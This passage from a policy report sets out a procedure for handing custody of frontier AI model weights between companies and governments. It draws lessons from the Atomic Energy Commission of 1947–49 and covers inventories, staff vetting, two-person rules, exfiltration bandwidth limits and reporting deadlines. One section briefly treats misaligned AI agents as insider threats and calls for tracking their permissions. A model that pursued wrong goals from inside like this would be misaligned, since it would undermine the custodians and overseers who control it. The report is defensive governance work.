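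This procedure and its suggested time limits are inferences from the Commission's troubles between 1947 and 1949, and no government or company is known to have adopted the procedure. Recent guidance on AI security supports parts of it, but mostly covers how a company should protect its own model rather than how to transfer one to a new custodian.

### Current guidance on protecting weights

Security specialists rate the protection of model weights on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a developer at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. A developer at level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations.

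RAND (2024) advised developers to gather all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, and pay outsiders to test the defences. It judged these measures feasible within a year, though none was in wide use. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that a developer could introduce in six to twelve months to counter 31 kinds of attack.

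Sources differ on how secure frontier AI companies are. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog article, rates them at roughly level 3 overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* more cautiously reports that security varies across the industry and that some developers have made no public commitments about it. A new custodian should therefore inspect the particular company's security instead of relying on the industry average.

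*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most demanding guidance. It is a preliminary draft by a task force that includes security engineers from frontier companies. Under the draft, the weights would be kept in "weight enclaves", isolated systems that run only approved code, inside a network with no outside connections. Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave each enclave, so that copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt.

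If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, limiting outgoing data to about 500,000 bits a second would make stealing them take a year. But all the model's users would have to share that limit, which is roughly 60,000 characters of plain text a second. That might be enough for a research laboratory, but not for a service with millions of customers. The task force hopes to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The date is that late partly because secure buildings and chips take years to prepare. Anyone who received a frontier model before then would have to rely on weaker security.

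### Past failures and warning signs

Each of the six steps addresses a specific failure in the Commission's first years. The warning signs are inferences about how the same failure might look in an AI handover.

| Step | What went wrong, 1947–49 | Sign that it is going wrong again |
|---|---|---|
| List copies and people | The Commission took over with inventories of only weapons and fissionable material | Copies and accounts keep turning up after the holder has declared the list complete |
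| Recheck people | The Act set no deadline, and some of the hardest cases waited until late July 1947 | Investigators finish the easy cases while people with the widest access still wait |
| Assume earlier theft | The Commission admitted Fuchs in November 1947 on British assurances | Managers cite the lack of known thefts as a reason not to change passwords |
| Name one custodian for each asset | Wigner and the Commission's staff disagreed about whether an Army safety order still applied | Nobody can say who may waive a rule |
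| Set reporting deadlines | The Joint Committee's chairman heard about the missing uranium after 79 days | Reports arrive only once somebody has a reassuring explanation |
| Agree what overseers may see | Lilienthal refused to give Hickenlooper personnel files, and the Commission reversed the policy in 1948 | Every request for information starts a new argument |

### Listing copies and people

The present holder should sign a list of every copy of the weights, including backups, partly trained versions and copies on cloud companies' machines. It should also sign a statement of what it has not checked. The receiver should then do at least some searching of its own, because a photograph that nobody had logged could not have appeared on the Army's lists.

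Counting will not work well while engineers keep making copies, so the holder would need to stop new copying for a day or two. This would disrupt training, which normally involves saving the model repeatedly. Only a few people should be able to read the finished list, because a thief could use it to find the copies.

The list of people has to include contractors. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A list of only Anthropic's employees would not have included that contractor.

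The handover should also cover AI agents. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats a model that pursues the wrong goals as a kind of insider. Thiergart and colleagues also count such models as an insider threat, although their first draft contains no measures specifically for them. At a minimum, the receiver needs to know which agents are running, what each may do, and whose passwords it uses.

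### Rechecking people

The receiver could set three deadlines for vetting staff: 30 days for people who can copy the weights or switch off safeguards, 90 days for those who work with unreleased models, and a year for everyone else. Current guidance supports this order but does not give these dates. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends basic screening for most employees, a closer look at foreign contacts for those who use unreleased models or run dangerous tests on them, and the most rigorous checks for the few who could move raw weights.

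Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five tiers by access and would recheck them every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. Rechecking would give a new custodian a chance to notice someone who became disloyal after joining.

The hardest choice is what people may do while they wait. A compromise between suspending them and changing nothing is to let them keep working but require two of them to approve any copying of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose two-person approval for weight operations generally, with at least one of the two from the highest tier.

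A two-person rule works best if people cannot choose their partners. Suppose 60 people may approve copying and two of them are spies. There are

60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770

possible pairs, so a random draw would put the two spies together only once in 1,770 times on average. If they can arrange to work the same shift, the rule offers almost no protection. Random pairing costs time, though, and some urgent repairs would have to wait for a second person.

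Even a good recheck will miss some people. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that foreign agents are hard to catch even with world-class personnel security. The receiver should set clear deadlines for the investigations but not assume that everyone who passes is trustworthy.

### Assuming earlier theft

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company might miss a theft or choose not to announce it.

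People have stolen other AI secrets. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that in January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer of taking thousands of pages of trade secrets to benefit China. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and prosecutors charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* adds that some OpenAI staff had been raising concerns since before late 2022. They said anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security program was working. The timing gives that claim some support, since prosecutors date the device to late September and the arrest came within weeks. But finding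 one recorder does not show what earlier insiders took when controls were looser.

The receiver should therefore plan as if a rival already had the weights. It would change every password and encryption key, rebuild the machines that hold the model from clean software, and check whether each of its plans would still work if the model were no longer secret. These precautions also matter for public safety, because someone with stolen weights could remove the safeguards and pass the model on, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out. If the model can break into a widely used program, for example, the receiver should help repair that program rather than hope nobody else can run the model.

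How far to take this depends on cost. New passwords are cheap, but replacing a possibly stolen model with a better one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Managers who sensibly assume theft could also come to suspect everyone they inherited. They can reduce that risk by explaining that they would take the same precautions no matter who had worked there before.

### One custodian for each asset

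The weights, the encryption keys, the training code, the running agents, the test results and the personnel files should each have one named custodian who controls access to them. Each custodian also needs a deputy, or urgent work will stop whenever the custodian is asleep or ill. Before the transfer, the receiver should list the safety rules that remain in force and name the person who may waive each one.

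The custodian should have only one employer, so that his interests are clear. Clear interests made Williams more useful to the Commission than Groves was. The receiver might prefer to appoint one of the old holder's managers, who would know the systems best, but such a manager could instead be an excellent deputy or adviser. The custodian may therefore know less at first than the people he supervises.

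The weights should normally stay where they are at first. The Army and the Commission did not move Hanford when it changed hands, and there is even less reason to rush a model into an unfamiliar building. If the model has to move between enclaves, Thiergart and colleagues would require encrypted physical media for any transfer above the network limit. The sender and receiver could each calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare the two to confirm that the complete model arrived.

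The old holder would still have its copy at that point. It could reasonably keep that copy until the receiver has run the model successfully, because otherwise a damaged drive could destroy the only working version. But two custodians would then hold the same weights. The transfer agreement should set a date for deleting the old copies and specify who may use them in the meantime.

### Deadlines for bad news

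A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a 2-terabyte file of weights in about 27 minutes. In the 79 days before McMahon heard about the Argonne bottle, the thief could have made more than 4,000 copies, though one would be enough. No committee could meet in 27 minutes, so the first deadline has to be for action rather than for a report. The officer on duty should be able to cut the connection at once, without asking anyone.

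After that, the officer could have one hour to tell the head of the receiving body. The body would have 24 hours to tell investigators and overseers, and a week to send them a written account. When these time limits start matters more than their exact length. They should start when somebody notices the problem, even if there is already a plausible innocent explanation, because the Chicago office lost five weeks in 1949 testing such an explanation.

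Quick reporting might stop a second theft, but preventing the first depends more on slowing outgoing data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes verifying inference, the computation that produces a model's answers, so that secretly stealing the model's weights would take days or years instead of minutes or hours. If that worked, a 24-hour reporting deadline would be much more useful than it is when the weights can be copied in 27 minutes.

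*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The strictest arrangement it outlines for AI would require both incident reports and quarterly risk reports. The incident reports are essential because a problem discovered at the start of a quarter could otherwise wait about 90 days for the next quarterly report, longer than McMahon waited in 1949.

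To limit false alarms, the receiver could give staff a day to resolve an ordinary mismatch in the records, but require them to immediately report a missing copy or an unexplained outgoing transfer.

### What overseers may see

Before the transfer, the receiver and its overseers should agree in writing on which information each overseer will get and when. Monthly figures would provide much of what overseers need, including how many copies of the model exist, how many people have access, how many are still waiting for a background check, and how many started work before theirs was finished. The security chapters of the Commission's early reports left out the last figure.

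Some information should go to fewer people. A congressional committee could see a summary of a doubtful personnel case without the person's name, and it rarely needs to know which building holds the model weights. Withholding information may cause overseers to miss mistakes, but it also reduces the risk that one of them will reveal it publicly, as Senator Johnson did on television in 1949.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House does not plan to publish details of its framework for judging the hacking risks of frontier models. The article argues that some secrecy could protect the government's own offensive and defensive abilities. This is a fair reason to keep the test questions from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a few cleared overseers, who could at least judge whether the tests were serious.

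Overseers also need information that does not come from the custodian. Mitch and colleagues include inspections, government attempts to break in, and protection for whistleblowers in their strictest arrangement. They expect it to achieve the highest security but place the heaviest burden on companies. That burden seems worth accepting for at least the first year after a handover, because the new custodian will itself be unsure what it has received.

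### A hypothetical handover

In an invented example, a company with 3,000 staff hands a model to a government agency. The company's log lists 40 copies of the weights, but searchers find only 37.

The three missing copies may not have been stolen. The searchers would check who last opened each copy, whether anyone recorded deleting it, and whether the storage bills show when the space became free. Perhaps an engineer wiped two of the machines and forgot to record it, and the bills support his account. The third copy was on a backup drive that nobody can find. If the drive was encrypted, the agency can make that copy practically useless by destroying every copy of the key. Otherwise, it should treat the third copy as stolen and report it that day.

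The searchers should also look in places not listed in the log. If they found two unlogged copies, there would be 39 copies in all, and about 5 per cent of them would have been missing from the log, which would be a good reason to search more widely. But a thief's copy would probably be somewhere the agency could not search.

Checking the staff is harder to plan. In 1947 two consultants forecast 250 contested cases among the Commission's 74,000 clearances. At that rate, the agency would have

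3,000 × 250 ÷ 74,000 ≈ 10

people whose cases needed a hard decision. The Commission's early cases suggest a higher rate of about 0.8 per cent, which would mean about 25 people.

Perhaps neither rate applies today. The 1947 workforce included many builders, guards and typists, and its investigators worried a great deal about Communist associations. Today's investigators worry more about foreign governments, and Just Security reports that about 70 per cent of the leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. Most of their cases would be easy to decide. But if one employee in ten had foreign contacts or money that required careful judgement, the agency would have 300 difficult cases instead of 10, and a review board designed for 10 would fall behind immediately.

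The order of the checks matters even more than the total. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 people can copy the weights, a thorough check takes 40 hours, and the agency has 15 investigators who each work 160 hours a month. They could check those 60 thoroughly in one month, but checking all 3,000 that way would take 50 months. The agency should therefore start with the 60 and give most of the others a lighter check.

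None of this is a reason to cancel the transfer. The agency could take control with a signed record that three copies were missing on that date, which would prevent a later argument about who lost them.

### From a company to a government

The most immediate problem would be inherited staff who are not American citizens. A government that required ordinary security clearances, which normally go only to citizens, could lose some of the people who understood the model best. Just Security suggests judging people mainly by their contacts and conduct. It cites a military export rule under which nationality alone does not bar someone from technical data. The rule allows certain transfers if the employer screens for regular travel, business ties and continuing contact with particular countries.

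Even with that approach, some employees would need individual export licences, because American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to his country. These employees could not do the controlled work until their licences were granted. The receiving agency should identify them before the transfer. Otherwise, it might be legally unable to give a key engineer access to the system on the first morning.

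The government could acquire only the weights, or it could also acquire the company's trade secrets, the methods used to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) on protecting those methods, explains that the methods are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise.

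An agency with only the weights, and not the company's methods, could run the model but might struggle to repair or improve it. It would have bought too little if its engineers had to call the company about every fault. The company would reasonably fear that the agency might pass its methods to a rival contractor. The agreement should therefore list the methods separately from the weights and state who may use them for the government and for what purposes.

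These steps could fail if the government can't pay enough to keep the staff who run the model. Congress exempted the Commission's employees from the normal civil service rules so that it could hire scientists more freely, but Hewlett and Duncan write that the Commission made little progress towards its own merit system in its first months. A government today would compete for staff with companies that are planning enormous stock market listings, and it could not offer shares. It could let staff remain employees of the company and run the model under contract, which would keep more of them but bring back the weaknesses of the Commission's contractor system.

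### From a government to a company

A government that returned a model would probably want to keep using it. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set rules for AI in national security work. It requires suppliers to get approval before disabling models that the government has deployed, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

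The rule makes sense for a commander who cannot have a supplier switch off a system during an operation. But the company could be responsible for a model it had no power to stop. The return agreement should say which copies the government keeps, who repairs them, and when the government must delete them. It should also name an official who can approve an emergency shutdown at any hour, since a swarm of faulty agents could do a lot of damage while the company looked for someone with that authority.

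The government's cleared staff might not come with the model. The two sides could agree that the government will lend people to the company for a fixed period, as the Army lent officers to the Commission. The company would also have to check its own recruits, with fewer means than the government has. In California, where most frontier companies have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the candidate the nature and scope of the inquiry and let the candidate request a copy of the report. This protects applicants from false allegations, but it could also show a foreign agent what investigators know.

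Federal help might solve part of this. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, the June memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies, and these partnerships may include help with checking staff. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive evidence and give the company only a recommendation on access. The company would then have to act on reports whose sources it could not examine, as the Commission did with reports from the FBI.

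Liability for a stolen copy of the model would depend on whether it was stolen before or after the government returned the model to the company. If a copy appeared a year after the return, it might be impossible to tell which. The company might refuse to take the model back unless the government agreed to pay for losses that began before the return. But if the government promised to pay for all losses, the company would have less reason to look for thefts. The government could instead cover losses that the company reports within a fixed period, perhaps two years, if the evidence shows that they began before the return. Both sides would need the signed list of copies for this to work.

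### When checking takes too long

Delay can itself be dangerous, because a powerful model may be doing useful defensive work and a rival may be catching up while the new custodian counts the model's copies. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that in the first month of testing, Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in various programs. At that pace, switching such a model off for 18 days would delay the discovery of about 6,000 flaws, some of which criminals might find first. Staff who do not know who will employ them may also leave.

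These are good reasons not to wait for every check, and most of the procedure can happen after the transfer. Before the transfer, the receiver needs a first list of copies and people, a two-person rule for copying, a limit on outgoing traffic, new passwords for the agents, and a named custodian for each asset. A well-organised company could probably do this in a week or two without switching the model off for ordinary users. The full recheck, the wider search for copies and the rebuilding of machines can follow on fixed dates. Waiting for all of RAND's level 3 controls could take up to a year.

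The checks before the transfer should also have a time limit, and 30 days seems reasonable. That is the maximum for the government's voluntary review of new models, down from an earlier figure of 90. Anyone who wants longer should have to show the overseers a specific problem, such as an unexplained copy. If the present holder is under suspicion, the receiver should take control of the outgoing connections on the first day and take inventory afterwards.

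A fast transfer means accepting some unknown losses. The receiver might learn in the third month that a copy disappeared long before the transfer, but delaying the transfer by three months would not have recovered it.
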